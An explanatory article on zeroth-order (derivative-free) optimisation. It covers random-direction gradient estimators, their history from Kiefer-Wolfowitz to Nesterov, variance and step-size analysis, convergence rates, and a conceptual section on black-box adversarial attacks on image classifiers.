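# Zeroth-order optimisation from function values: random-direction gradient estimates, black-box attacks on image classifiers, and learned embeddings

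## Minimising a function whose gradient is out of reach

Zeroth-order optimisation minimises a function by measuring its value at chosen points, without computing its gradient. A function's value is its zeroth derivative and its gradient is its first, so methods that use gradients are called first-order and methods that use only values are called zeroth-order. *Derivative-free optimization methods* (Larson, Menickelly and Wild, 2019) lists derivative-free, gradient-free, black-box and simulation-based optimisation among the other names for much the same field.

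The idea dates from the 1950s, but its uses in machine learning are recent. According to Liu, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, researchers before 2023 mostly applied it to the inputs of neural networks, searching for altered images that fool a classifier or for prompts that get better answers from a language model. Since then a fast-growing literature has applied it to the networks' weights, which can number in the billions. The difficulty comes from the number of variables, or dimension, always written d here. Each measurement, or query, returns a single number, while the gradient consists of d numbers. For some functions, working without the gradient takes about d times as much work, which would be hopeless for a billion weights. For others it takes far less, and much of the research on the subject tries to find out which functions these are.

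### The gradient and its price

The objective function, the function to minimise, takes a list of d numbers and returns one number that measures how bad the choice is, such as the error of a network or the drag on a wing. Its gradient at a point is a list of d slopes, each giving the rate at which the value rises when one variable increases and the others stay fixed. The gradient points in the direction of steepest ascent, so gradient descent subtracts from each variable its slope times a small number called the step size. It then computes the gradient at the new point and repeats.

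Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, use a two-variable function that serves well here:

f(x₁, x₂) = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂)

At the point (2, 5) its value is 11.652. The slope in x₁ is 1/x₁ + x₂ = 5.5, and the slope in x₂ is x₁ − cos(x₂), about 1.716. With a step size of 0.1, one step leads to (1.45, 4.828), where the value is 8.366. (The function has no lowest point, since it falls without limit as x₁ approaches zero, so it can illustrate a step but never an arrival.)

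Backpropagation computes the gradients of large neural networks. It is a case of a general technique called automatic differentiation, which can be illustrated with f(x₁, x₂) = ln x₁ + x₁x₂ − sin x₂ at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. The computer first evaluates f in small operations and keeps the results: ln 2 = 0.693, 2 × 5 = 10, sin 5 = −0.959, then the sum 10.693 and the final value 11.652. It then goes through the operations in reverse and works out how much the final value would change if each intermediate result changed. The logarithm contributes 1/2 to the slope in x₁. The product contributes 5 to the slope in x₁ and 2 to the slope in x₂. The sine contributes −cos 5, or −0.284, to the slope in x₂. This single backward pass gives both slopes, 5.5 in x₁ and 1.716 in x₂.

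One backward pass computes the whole gradient, however many variables there are. Baydin and colleagues report that this takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically two or three times as much. The review *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) calls this by its standard name, the cheap gradient principle, and credits the observation to Phil Wolfe.

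Function values alone are also enough to estimate the slopes. Moving x₁ from 2 to 2.01 raises f by 0.05499, and dividing by 0.01 gives a slope of 5.499. The same change to x₂ gives 1.712. Both estimates are close to the true slopes, and a smaller change would bring them closer, until the computer's rounding errors became large relative to the difference between the two function values. The estimate took three queries, one at the starting point and one for each variable, so with d variables it takes d + 1. Baydin and colleagues timed this method and automatic differentiation on a formula for the energy of a mixed fluid. With one variable, differences of function values took 1.08 times as long as evaluating the function, and automatic differentiation took 1.52 times as long. With 50 variables, differences took about 29 times as long as evaluating the function, and automatic differentiation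 about twice as long.

### Reasons to do without it

Since the early 1980s, programmers have been able to automatically convert any program made of differentiable operations into one that computes its gradient. The new program needs at most four times as much computation as the original, though the constant depends on how operations are counted. In *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (2011), Yurii Nesterov wrote that this seemed to have "destroyed the last arguments" for derivative-free optimisation, and that the methods almost vanished from practice for several decades.

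He then gave reasons for their return, most of which still hold. One was old software that computes only the value of a function and is too expensive to rewrite. A similar problem arises today when a company offers a model only through an interface. Customers can send in an image or a prompt and get an answer, but the weights stay on the company's servers, so customers can't run a backward pass. Liu and colleagues add simulators, and systems that combine neural networks with tools and symbolic logic, where some of the parts have no useful derivative.

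Another reason was memory. The backward pass in the example needed the numbers 2 and 5 from the forward pass, and a large network produces far more of these intermediate results. In the worst case, the storage they need grows in proportion to the number of operations. A program can save memory by storing only some of the results and recomputing the rest, but this takes more time. *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) notes that for models with billions of parameters, the stored results often exceed the hardware's memory. This has made methods that only run the model forwards attractive for adapting language models.

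Nesterov also argued that a programmer's time may cost more than the computer's. This argument has weakened the most, because frameworks such as PyTorch now differentiate ordinary programs with little extra work. His remaining reason concerned functions with corners. A function has no single slope at a corner, and the chain rule breaks down. The only automatic technique he knew of took on the order of d times as much computation as the function itself, the same factor that the cheap gradient principle had removed.

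These reasons make a derivative-free method necessary, whereas convenience is a weaker reason to choose one. Larson and colleagues warn that choosing a derivative-free method usually reduces accuracy, increases computing time, or limits the size of problem one can handle. They also point out that the name "derivative-free" can be confusing, because a function may have a gradient that the user cannot obtain. Most of the methods in their survey address this situation. A function with no gradient at certain points poses a separate difficulty, and a user may face either or both.

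### Convex, smooth and Lipschitz

What anyone can prove about a method depends on the shape of the function, and three properties come up again and again.

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. A function is smooth if its gradient exists at every point and moving a distance r changes the gradient by at most a fixed multiple of r. A function is Lipschitz if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for some fixed L and all x and y. A Lipschitz function is continuous but may have corners.

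Three functions of one variable separate these properties:

- The function x² is convex and smooth, since its slope 2x changes at the constant rate 2. It is not Lipschitz on the whole line, because the slope grows without limit. On a bounded stretch it is, and between −10 and 10 the constant L is 20.
- The absolute value |x| is convex, and Lipschitz with constant 1. It is not smooth, because its slope switches from −1 to 1 at zero.
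- The step function that equals 0 for negative x and 1 otherwise has none of the three properties. The line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1) has height ½ at zero, where the function already equals 1, so it is not convex. The value changes by 1 over an arbitrarily short distance, so it is not Lipschitz, and at the jump there is no slope at all.

The step function also poses a more practical problem. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so at a point on the upper level the gradient gives no information about which way to move. Neither does a small change in the input, unless it crosses the jump.

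### Classifiers, adversarial examples and embeddings

The label an image classifier assigns is a step function of this kind. The classifier takes an image as a list of pixel values and computes a score for each class, usually as probabilities that add up to one. The label is the class with the highest score. As the pixels change, the scores change gradually, but the label stays the same until another class has the highest score. The input dimension is large. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in total.

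An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a deep network misclassify it, and that the same change could cause an error in another network trained on different data. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a picture of a panda and an altered copy that can look identical to the human eye, though the network classifies only the original correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) stressed that the network can also give the wrong answer with high confidence.

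Finding a slightly altered image that the classifier gets wrong is a minimisation problem. The variables are the pixel values, and the objective combines the size of the change with how far the classifier still scores the right class above the others. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one the attacker chose in advance. Anyone who has the network can solve the problem by gradient descent, because the backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also compute it for the pixels.

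This is white-box access, in which the attacker has the model's internals and can compute its gradients. With black-box access the attacker can only submit inputs and read the answers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies black-box attacks by what those answers contain. In a score-based attack the attacker receives the confidence scores, and in a decision-based attack, here called a label-only attack, just the predicted class. NIST names zeroth-order optimisation as a popular method for score-based attacks, where a 2017 attack on image classifiers first made it prominent. An attacker may also avoid estimating gradients by training a substitute model to imitate the target and attacking the substitute with ordinary gradients. This approach relies on the tendency, observed by Szegedy and colleagues, for one network's adversarial examples to fool another.

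An embedding is a list of numbers that a model learns during training to represent a word, a prompt or an image. Words are discrete, but anyone with access to a word's embedding can change its numbers by amounts as small as 0.01. An optimiser can therefore tune a set of embedding vectors directly. Such a set, placed before the user's input, is called a soft prompt, and it need not correspond to any actual words.

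### Other searches that use only values

Zeroth-order optimisation is the branch of derivative-free methods that imitates gradient descent. In *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) break it into three repeated steps: estimate the gradient from function values, use the estimate to choose a direction, and move in that direction. The standard estimate, the two-point estimator, compares the function's values at two points along a random direction.

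Other derivative-free methods use function values differently. Accept-if-better random search samples a point near the current one and moves there if the value is lower, ignoring the size of the improvement. It fits the description that Larson and colleagues adopt for direct-search methods generally, that such a method "does not 'in its heart' develop an approximate gradient". Evolution strategies randomly perturb a population of candidate points, score each one and recombine the best. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots with a version that weights each Gaussian perturbation by its score and averages the results, and they point out that this is the zeroth-order gradient estimate. It descends on a smoothed function, the average of the original over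 random perturbations, which has a gradient even where the original jumps. Bayesian optimisation differs most from gradient descent. It fits a statistical model to all the values measured so far, predicts the value and the uncertainty at every untried point, and uses those predictions to pick the next query. This is worthwhile when each evaluation takes minutes or hours and only a few hundred are possible. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, thought it best suited to fewer than 20 variables, but later work has gone well beyond that. *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (2024) reports strong results with up to thousands of variables after minor changes to the model's assumptions, and Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, matched the best specialised methods on problems of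 60 to 6,000 variables with little more than linear regression. The colour image above still has about 25 times as many pixel values as the largest of those problems has variables.

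## From one variable at a time to one random direction, 1952 to 2011

### Differences under noise

Changing one variable by 0.01 and dividing the change in the function by 0.01 gives a good estimate of the slope when the measurements are exact. Statisticians in the 1950s studied the harder case where every measurement contains random error. Someone looking for the dose of fertiliser with the highest average yield can only plant plots and weigh the harvest, and two plots with the same dose give different weights. *Stochastic Estimation of the Maximum of a Regression Function* (Kiefer and Wolfowitz, 1952) gave a scheme that starts at an arbitrary point and approaches the point where such an unknown average is highest, using only the observations.

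Their scheme handles one variable. At step n it takes one observation y a little above the current point and another the same distance below, and then moves:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + aₙ · [y(xₙ + cₙ) − y(xₙ − cₙ)] / cₙ

Changing the plus sign to a minus turns the rule into a search for a minimum. As n grows, the width cₙ shrinks so that the difference approaches the true slope, and the step size aₙ shrinks so that random errors move the point less. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved convergence for functions that have a single maximum and curve downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount.

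Blum extended the scheme to d variables in 1954, as Cicek, Broadie and Zeevi describe in *An Adaptive Multidimensional Version of the Kiefer-Wolfowitz Stochastic Approximation Algorithm*. Blum's version changes one variable at a time, which takes d + 1 queries per step, or 2d when measuring on both sides of the point. Either way, the method estimates the full gradient before each move.

### Random steps

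Another line of work, from the 1960s, did not use the gradient. Stich, Müller and Gärtner recount its early history in *Optimization of Convex Functions with Random Pursuit* (2011). Rastrigin studied random search with steps of a fixed length, accepting a step only if it improved the function value. Schumer and Steiglitz adjusted the step length during the search to maximise the expected progress. Mutseniyeks and Rastrigin moved to the lowest point along each random line.

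These searches take a handful of queries per step, whatever the dimension. But accepting or rejecting a trial wastes information. If a step makes the function much worse, then a step the opposite way would probably have made it much better, and a search that merely rejects the trial ignores this. Polyak analysed a scheme that uses the size of the change as well as its sign:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − h · [f(xₖ + μu) − f(xₖ)] / μ · u

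Here u is a random direction of length one, μ is the perturbation size and h is the step size. If the function rises steeply along u, the point moves far back along u, and if the function falls, the point moves forward. Polyak proved that the scheme converges as μ shrinks to zero. Nesterov later pointed out that this result included no explicit rules for choosing the parameters and no rate of convergence.

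### Why one direction is enough on average

Polyak's update is gradient descent with the two-point estimator in place of the gradient. Two function values can't determine d slopes, but the update still works because the errors cancel on average.

Suppose each of the d components of u is +1 or −1, with equal probability and independently of the others. Write g₁, …, g_d for the slopes that make up the gradient. Over a short distance a smooth function is nearly linear, so

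f(x + μu) ≈ f(x) + μ(g₁u₁ + g₂u₂ + … + g_d u_d)

Subtracting f(x) and dividing by μ leaves the sum in brackets, which is the slope of the function along u. This is one number in which all d slopes are mixed together. Multiplying it by u gives a vector with d components, and the first of them is

g₁u₁² + g₂u₁u₂ + … + g_d u₁u_d

The factor u₁² is always 1, and u₁u₂ is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, so it averages zero, as do the other mixed products. The first component therefore averages g₁. The same holds for every other component, so the average of the vector is the gradient.

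In matrix notation the estimate is uuᵀg, where g is the gradient and uuᵀ is the d × d matrix with u_i u_j in row i and column j. The average of uuᵀ is the identity matrix, so the estimate averages to g. The argument uses no other property of u, and therefore also holds for directions with independent standard Gaussian components. For directions drawn uniformly from the vectors of length one, Stich and colleagues prove that the average of uuᵀ is the identity divided by d, so the estimate must be multiplied by d.

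The estimator has two common forms:

- One-sided: [f(x + μu) − f(x)] / μ · u
- Two-sided: [f(x + μu) − f(x − μu)] / (2μ) · u

The function f = x₁² + 2x₂² + 3x₃² has value 6 and gradient (2, 4, 6) at the point (1, 1, 1). Let u = (1, −1, 1) and μ = 0.1. The function equals 6.46 at (1.1, 0.9, 1.1) and 5.66 at (0.9, 1.1, 0.9). The two-sided slope along u is 0.8/0.2 = 4, which matches the true slope, 2 − 4 + 6. Multiplying this slope by u gives the gradient estimate (4, −4, 4).

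This estimate is poor, and its x₂ component even has the wrong sign. The estimate still points uphill overall, because its inner product with the true gradient is 8 − 16 + 24 = 16, the square of the slope along u. A square is never negative, so an estimate with an accurate slope can be useless but can't point downhill.

There are eight possible sign vectors in three dimensions. A vector and its opposite give the same two-sided estimate, so four cases cover them all:

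| u (or its opposite) | Slope along u | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 12 | (12, 12, 12) |
| (1, 1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| (1, −1, 1) | 4 | (4, −4, 4) |
| (−1, 1, 1) | 8 | (−8, 8, 8) |
| Average | | (2, 4, 6) |

None of the four estimates is close to the gradient, yet their average is exactly right.

### Simultaneous perturbation

Other researchers had already applied random directions to the noisy problems that Kiefer and Wolfowitz studied when James Spall, of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, developed his own version. He published the method in 1987 and its main theory in 1992, under the name simultaneous perturbation. It changes all the variables at once by random amounts Δ₁, …, Δ_d, multiplied by a small number that is here again written μ. It takes one measurement on each side of the current point, and estimates the slope in variable i as

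[y(x + μΔ) − y(x − μΔ)] / (2μΔᵢ)

Spall's estimator divides by the perturbation, whereas the two-point estimator multiplies by it. If every Δᵢ is +1 or −1, the results are the same because 1/Δᵢ equals Δᵢ. But a Gaussian number is sometimes very close to zero, and dividing by it produces a very large estimate. Spall's conditions therefore exclude the Gaussian and uniform distributions, and he recommended random signs.

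Spall (1998), in *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, claimed that one random change of all the variables together helps the search as much as changing each variable separately. If so, the whole search, and not just each step, needs d times fewer measurements. His example was a simulated wastewater plant, where a neural network with 412 weights controlled the purity of the water and the methane by-product. Changing one weight at a time took 824 measurements per step, and simultaneous perturbation took two. After 80 steps the two methods had reached similar accuracy, with 65,920 and 160 measurements respectively.

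In other applications the method saved time. Spall's colleagues used it to locate buried objects from electrical measurements at the surface. It took about four minutes on a 1990s PC, while conventional differences would have taken six or seven hours. Timing traffic signals requires watching real traffic for each measurement, and Spall estimated that changing all the signals together would cut the work from years or decades to several months.

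Spall supported the claim by proving that, as the number of measurements grows, the ratio of measurements the random-direction method needs to those the one-variable-at-a-time method needs for equal accuracy approaches 1/d. His intuition was that the errors in individual directions average out over many steps. They do, but only if the steps are small enough, and how small depends on how widely the estimates scatter.

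### One query instead of two

Some problems allow only one measurement per step. *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* (Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, 2008; first presented in 2005) gives the example of a company that decides each week how much to spend on each of d advertising channels. It learns its total profit at the end of the week, and by the next week the market has changed. A second measurement would come from a different function, so the difference between the two would be meaningless.

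Their estimate simply leaves out the subtraction. In the one-sided form, the subtracted term is f(x)u/μ. The value f(x) is the same for every direction and u averages zero, so the term averages zero too. What remains is the one-point estimator:

f(x + μu) / μ · u

For directions of length one, the formula again needs the extra factor d. In the example with u = (1, −1, 1), the multiplier is 6.46/0.1 = 64.6, so the estimate is (64.6, −64.6, 64.6), compared with (4, −4, 4) for the two-sided estimate. The opposite direction gives (−56.6, 56.6, −56.6). These two estimates average to (4, −4, 4), and the average over all eight sign vectors is again (2, 4, 6).

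The one-point estimator is right on average but far off on each draw. Most of its length comes from the function's value, 6, which gives no information about which way to go. Adding 100 to the function would leave the gradient unchanged but raise every multiplier by 1,000 at μ = 0.1. Reducing μ also makes the estimate worse. In the example, its average squared length rises from about 11,200 at μ = 0.1 to about 1.08 million at μ = 0.01, while that of the two-sided estimate is 168 at both.

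Flaxman and colleagues also proved that, at any fixed μ, the average of the estimates is exactly the gradient of the smoothed function, even if f itself has corners. The same is true of the two-point estimator. The convergence proofs deal with how far the smoothed function can differ from f and how that difference affects the optimisation.

They credit earlier one-point estimates to Granichin and to Spall. Spall (1997), in *A One-measurement Form of Simultaneous Stochastic Approximation*, expanded his estimate into a series to find the source of its errors. The function's value and its curvature both contribute terms unrelated to the slope. These terms cancel exactly at every step when the function is measured on both sides, but with a single measurement they only average to zero over many steps.

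Spall then compared the two forms on a noisy polynomial in five variables. At one step size, 3,042 measurements with the one-point form were about as accurate as 4,000 with the two-point form. At a larger step size, 4,000 one-point measurements roughly matched 2,828 two-point measurements. The test favoured the one-point form because the polynomial is zero at its minimum, so the useless term fades as the search approaches that point. From some starting points further away, the one-point search diverged while the two-point search converged. Spall recommended two measurements for most problems and kept the one-point form mainly for control systems that may change between measurements.

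### The spread of the estimates and the size of the steps

Nesterov's 2011 paper gave rules for choosing h and μ with a proven rate of convergence, which Polyak's scheme had lacked. He used Gaussian directions and multiplied by u instead of dividing, so values near zero did no harm. Smoothing a function by random perturbation was already an old idea. Yu (2020), in *Randomized smoothing*, traces the version with fixed-length directions to a 1983 book by Nemirovski and Yudin. According to Nesterov, they analysed the one-point formula. He analysed the difference formula, whose estimates have an average squared length that stays bounded as μ shrinks, and reached more optimistic conclusions.

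The average squared length of the estimate follows from a short calculation. Suppose μ is so small that the slope along u is exact. The coordinates can be rotated so that the gradient lies along the first axis, because Gaussian directions look the same after any rotation. The slope along u is then ‖g‖u₁, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, and the squared length of the estimate is

‖g‖² u₁² (u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d²)

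The square of a standard Gaussian number averages 1 and its fourth power averages 3. The u₁⁴ term contributes 3 and each of the other d − 1 terms contributes 1, so the mean squared length is (d + 2)‖g‖². Nesterov's proof uses the slightly looser bound (d + 4)‖g‖².

In the example, the squared length of the gradient is 4 + 16 + 36 = 56. The Gaussian estimates have a mean squared length d + 2 times as large, which is 5 × 56 = 280. For random signs the multiplier is d, which gives the 168 above. It is also d for directions of length one and for a single variable chosen at random, once those estimates are multiplied by d. The choice of distribution matters somewhat with three variables but hardly matters with a thousand.

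Long estimates cause steps to overshoot. In the example, a step of 0.2 times the true gradient lowers the function from 6 to 0.56. The same step size with the four estimates in the table gives values of 11.76, 6, 6.64 and 8.56. Their average is 8.24, worse than the starting point, even though every nonzero estimate gives a step in a downhill direction. With a step size of 0.1, the average falls to 3.76.

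Let L be the fastest rate at which the gradient g can change. A step of size h using the random-direction estimate lowers the function by about h‖g‖² on average, as it would with the true gradient. Curvature can offset this decrease by up to ½Lh² times the squared length of the step vector, which is on average d + 2 times larger for the estimate than for the gradient. The best step size is therefore 1/((d + 2)L) instead of the 1/L used in gradient descent, and the guaranteed progress per step shrinks by the same factor. Each step needs two queries instead of the d + 1 needed to estimate the full gradient, but the search needs about d times as many steps.

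Nesterov used a step size of 1/(4(d + 4)L), the longest that his theory justified. In his tests on a standard hard function, gradient descent reached the tightest accuracy in 7,654 steps, while the random method took about 31,058 × d steps, or about 4d times as many. He thought the factor of four probably came from his cautious step size.

The spread is proportional to the squared length of the gradient, so it shrinks as the search approaches a minimum. The usual analysis of noisy gradients assumes only that the noise stays below some fixed level, so the step size must keep decreasing. On a smooth function with exact values, Nesterov could hold the step size constant and still get as close to the minimum as he liked by choosing μ small enough.

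### How far to probe

The perturbation size μ also introduces an error. In the example, the one-sided estimate along (1, −1, 1) with μ = 0.1 gives a slope of 4.6 instead of the true 4. The extra 0.6 comes from the function's curvature and is proportional to μ, so at μ = 1 the estimated slope is 10. The two-sided form gives exactly 4 in both cases, because the curvature raises both measurements equally and its effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other. On functions more complicated than a quadratic, some error remains, but it shrinks with μ² instead of μ.

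However, a very small μ gives poor slope estimates when the function values are inexact, because dividing by μ magnifies any error in them. Suppose the values are rounded to two decimals. At μ = 0.001, the true values are 6.000 and about 6.004, which both round to 6.00, so the estimated slope is 0 instead of about 4. At μ = 0.002, the second value rounds to 6.01 and the estimated slope is 5. Measurement noise causes the same kind of error.

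Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, put both effects into one bound. Suppose every value is accurate to within e. If the search changes one variable at a time and measures on one side, the error in the estimated gradient is at most

√d · (Lμ/2 + 2e/μ)

The first term grows with μ and the second shrinks, and their sum is smallest at μ = 2√(e/L). In the example with two-decimal rounding, e is 0.005 and L is 6, so the best μ is about 0.06. For two-sided differences the bound is √d · (Mμ²/6 + e/μ), where M limits how fast the curvature can change. Berahas and colleagues recommend setting μ to the cube root of 6e/M in this case.

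The two-sided form is more accurate because it works with a much larger μ. If e is 10⁻¹⁶, about the limit of double-precision arithmetic, and L and M both equal 1, the one-sided recipe gives μ = 2 × 10⁻⁸ and an error of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per variable. The two-sided recipe gives a μ of about 8 × 10⁻⁶ and an error about 800 times smaller, but it needs up to twice as many queries.

Neither recipe is much help to someone who doesn't know e, L or M, as is usual with a black box. Cicek and colleagues showed how much error a bad guess can leave. They maximised a smooth function of two variables through heavy noise, starting with differences that were too narrow. After 10,000 steps the mean squared distance from the maximum was still 305. They then let the algorithm widen the differences whenever an estimate pointed out of the region known to contain the maximum, and lengthen the steps too. It typically made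 the differences eight times wider and the steps ten times longer, and the mean squared distance fell to 31.

A random Gaussian direction u has a length of about √d, so with d = 1,000, a μ of 0.001 moves the point by about 0.03. Nesterov's rule for smooth functions therefore lowers μ in proportion to 1/(d + 4). With d = 1,000, L = 1 and a target accuracy of 0.01 in the function's value, the rule gives a μ of about 0.0001. On his test function, the search with μ chosen this way needed 31,058 blocks of d steps on average, almost the same as the 31,055 it needed with exact slopes.

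### Averaging over several directions

Liu and colleagues emphasise in their primer that no choice of μ removes the variance from the random direction. They describe the most common remedy, which is to average the estimates from b independent directions. The average has the same expected value as a single estimate, and its variance is b times smaller.

For Gaussian directions, the mean squared error of one estimate is (d + 1)‖g‖², which is the estimate's mean squared length minus the squared length of the gradient. In the three-variable example this is 280 − 56 = 224. Averaging over four directions reduces it to 56, so the typical error is as long as the gradient itself, and averaging over a hundred reduces it to about 2.2. Averaging over b directions takes b + 1 queries in the one-sided form, because all the directions share the measurement at x, and 2b in the two-sided form.

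A more accurate estimate allows a longer step, but the extra queries have to come from somewhere. The trade is easiest to see on a round bowl, f = ½‖x‖², with 1,000 variables. One-sided estimates with a very small μ and the best fixed step size give these averages:

| Directions averaged | Queries per step | Share of the remaining height that a step removes | Height left after at most 1,001 queries |
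|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1% | 61% |
| 10 | 11 | 1.0% | 40% |
| 100 | 101 | 9.1% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 50% | 50% |
| Each variable once, no randomness | 1,001 | 100% | 0% |

For the same number of queries, averaging ten directions per step works better than using one, mostly because the ten share one measurement at x. Averaging more than ten gains little, and a thousand already does worse. A hundred short steps along noisy estimates make about as much progress as a few long steps along more accurate ones, so the user can choose b, the number of directions, for other reasons, such as how many queries can run in parallel.

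The last row shows a disadvantage of random directions. Changing each variable once takes as many function evaluations as averaging a thousand random directions, and gives a nearly exact gradient. The bowl exaggerates the advantage, since exact gradient descent reaches the bottom of a round bowl in a single step but would need many steps in a long narrow valley. But Berahas and colleagues found a similar disadvantage in general. They showed that the number of random directions needed to keep the error below a fixed fraction of the gradient's length must grow in proportion to d. The number they proved sufficient for an error of at most half the gradient's length, with 90% probability, is over 1,400 times d. That is a loose upper bound, and the variance calculation suggests that a few times d is typically enough. One-variable differences need only d. Berahas and colleagues concluded that random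 directions offered no theoretical or practical advantage in standard optimisation algorithms.

Spall's claim of a saving by a factor of d, which his wastewater simulation supported, seems to contradict this, but the saving arises when measurement noise dominates the error. This happens near a minimum, where the gradient is almost zero and the random direction therefore adds almost no spread. Suppose that each measurement has an independent random error. With two-sided differences, the error in each estimated slope is then the difference between two such errors divided by 2μ. Its typical size is the same whether the two measurements were used for one variable or all d of them. Changing one variable at a time therefore takes 2d measurements but is no more accurate than simultaneous perturbation, which takes two.

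Berahas and colleagues allowed any noise below a fixed limit, including noise chosen to do the most damage. They granted that randomness might help in some noisy setting, but wrote that nobody had yet found and analysed one. Spall's setting looks like a candidate, since his noise averages zero and his theorem describes the last stretch of a long search. Far from the minimum, the gradient is large compared with the noise and the factor of d returns. The wastewater simulation is consistent with this. The one-weight-at-a-time method improved much faster over its first few steps, though the first two used more than 1,600 measurements, ten times as many as simultaneous perturbation used in all 80 of its steps.

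## How many measurements a convex function needs, 2005 to 2026

On a smooth function, a search along random directions takes about d times as many steps as gradient descent. That calculation assumed the function is nearly straight over the distance μ, which is false at a corner. It also left open whether a better method could avoid the factor of d. Researchers now have most of the answers for convex functions, several only since July 2026.

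### Rounding off the corners

The standard remedy for corners is to minimise a local average of the function in place of the function itself. For a Gaussian direction u, the smoothed function is

f_μ(x) = the average of f(x + μu) over all u

For f(x) = |x| and μ = 0.1, nearly every perturbed point around x = 1 stays on the same straight branch, so the increases cancel the decreases and the average of f is 1, the same as |x|. At x = 0, every perturbation raises the value, and the average is about 0.08. The smoothed function is a V with a rounded tip about 0.08 above the corner, and its slope changes gradually from −1 to 1 instead of jumping. With μ = 0.01, the tip is about 0.008 above the corner and the slope changes ten times as fast.

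Nesterov bounded the gap between the two functions in d variables. If f is Lipschitz with constant L, moving from x to x + μu changes its value by at most μL‖u‖. The average change is therefore at most μL times the average length of u. The squared length of u averages d, and an average length never exceeds the square root of the average squared length. So, at every x,

|f_μ(x) − f(x)| ≤ μL√d

The smoothed function f_μ has a gradient everywhere, and Nesterov proved that this gradient changes at a rate of at most 2L√d/μ. A small μ keeps f_μ close to f but lets its gradient change quickly, and a large μ does the reverse. The bound on the gap between f_μ and f, multiplied by the bound on this rate, is 2L²d for every μ, so no choice of μ makes both small. The bound on the rate is loose. The change in the gradient along any one direction involves only the component of u in that direction, whose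 average size is 0.8 for every d, so the rate is at most 0.8L/μ. The product then becomes 0.8L²√d, which still grows with d.

### Steps with exact slopes and with differences

Let R be the distance from the starting point to the minimum, and let ε be how far above the minimum the final value may lie. On a smooth convex function whose gradient changes at a rate of at most M, gradient descent needs on the order of MR²/ε steps, and Nesterov's random search needs on the order of d times as many. He also built a random version of his fast gradient method, which reuses information from earlier steps. Its error after k steps shrinks like d²/k² instead of d/k, so the number of steps it needs grows like d/√ε, which is still linear in d. At ε = 0.0001, ignoring constants, the fast version needs 100d steps and the simple one 10,000d. In his tests, the fast version reached the simple search's tightest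 accuracy in about 955 blocks of d steps, compared with 31,058 for the simple search. The fast gradient method with true gradients took 233 steps.

Functions with corners are harder even for gradient methods, which need on the order of L²R²/ε² steps. Nesterov proved that a random-direction search takes at most (d + 4)L²R²/ε² steps if it uses the exact slope of the function along the random direction u, again about d times as many as a gradient method. If it uses a difference of two function values instead, his bound rises to 4(d + 4)²L²R²/ε². For d = 3,072, the number of values in a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, and with L = R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the two bounds are about 308,000 and 3.8 billion steps.

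The function f(x) = ‖x‖, the distance from the origin, accounts for the difference. Its gradient has length 1 everywhere except at the origin, where it has a corner. Away from the corner, the estimate is about √d long, as for any smooth function with a gradient of that length. At the origin the function rises in every direction, by μ‖u‖ over the distance probed, so the difference quotient is ‖u‖, or about √d. Multiplying by u gives an estimate of length about d, so its squared length is about d² instead of d, and the search has to take shorter steps. Exact slopes avoid the problem because a random step almost never lands exactly on a corner, whereas a finite difference is affected whenever its two points straddle one.

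In both results, the number of steps does not depend on μ, which only has to be small enough to keep f_μ close to f. The proofs for convex functions do not use the bound on how fast the smoothed gradient changes.

### A second measurement of the same sample

The objective is often an average, such as a network's error over all its training images, and each query measures it on one random sample. In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2014), Duchi, Jordan and colleagues asked how much it matters whether the search can measure the same sample at both x and x + μu.

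With two measurements per sample, they proved that the error after k steps is of order √(d/k) for smooth functions, and that no method limited to such pairs can do better by more than a constant factor. With one measurement per sample, no method can guarantee an error below the order of d/√k. Setting all the constants to 1 turns these rates into numbers of steps:

| Available at each step | Steps for error ε | With d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1 |
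|---|---|---|
| The full gradient on one sample | 1/ε² | 100 |
| Two function values on one sample | d/ε² | about 307,000 |
| One function value | at least d²/ε² | at least 944 million |

Including the constants in their theorems narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The guarantee for two measurements has a factor of 2 in the error, which raises the number of steps to about 1.2 million. The limit for one measurement has a factor of ¼, which lowers the minimum to about 59 million.

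The second measurement helps so much because it can reuse the first measurement's sample, which removes the randomness of the sample. Suppose one image gives an error of 3 and another an error of 0.5. If the search measures the first image at x and the second at x + μu with μ = 0.001, the difference of −2.5 becomes a slope of −2,500, which comes almost entirely from the difference between the images, not from the change in the weights. If it measures the first image at both points, the errors might be 3.000 and 2.999, giving a sensible slope of −1. A search with a single measurement can't subtract one error from another, so it must keep μ large enough to limit the noise, and a large μ smooths out the function's local detail.

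Measurements beyond the second help much less. With m measurements per sample, the best error after k samples is of order √(d/(mk)) until m reaches d, where it matches the rate for full gradients. Going from two measurements to four therefore halves the number of steps needed but leaves the total number of queries the same. For linear functions, even a second measurement improves the rate by no more than logarithmic factors.

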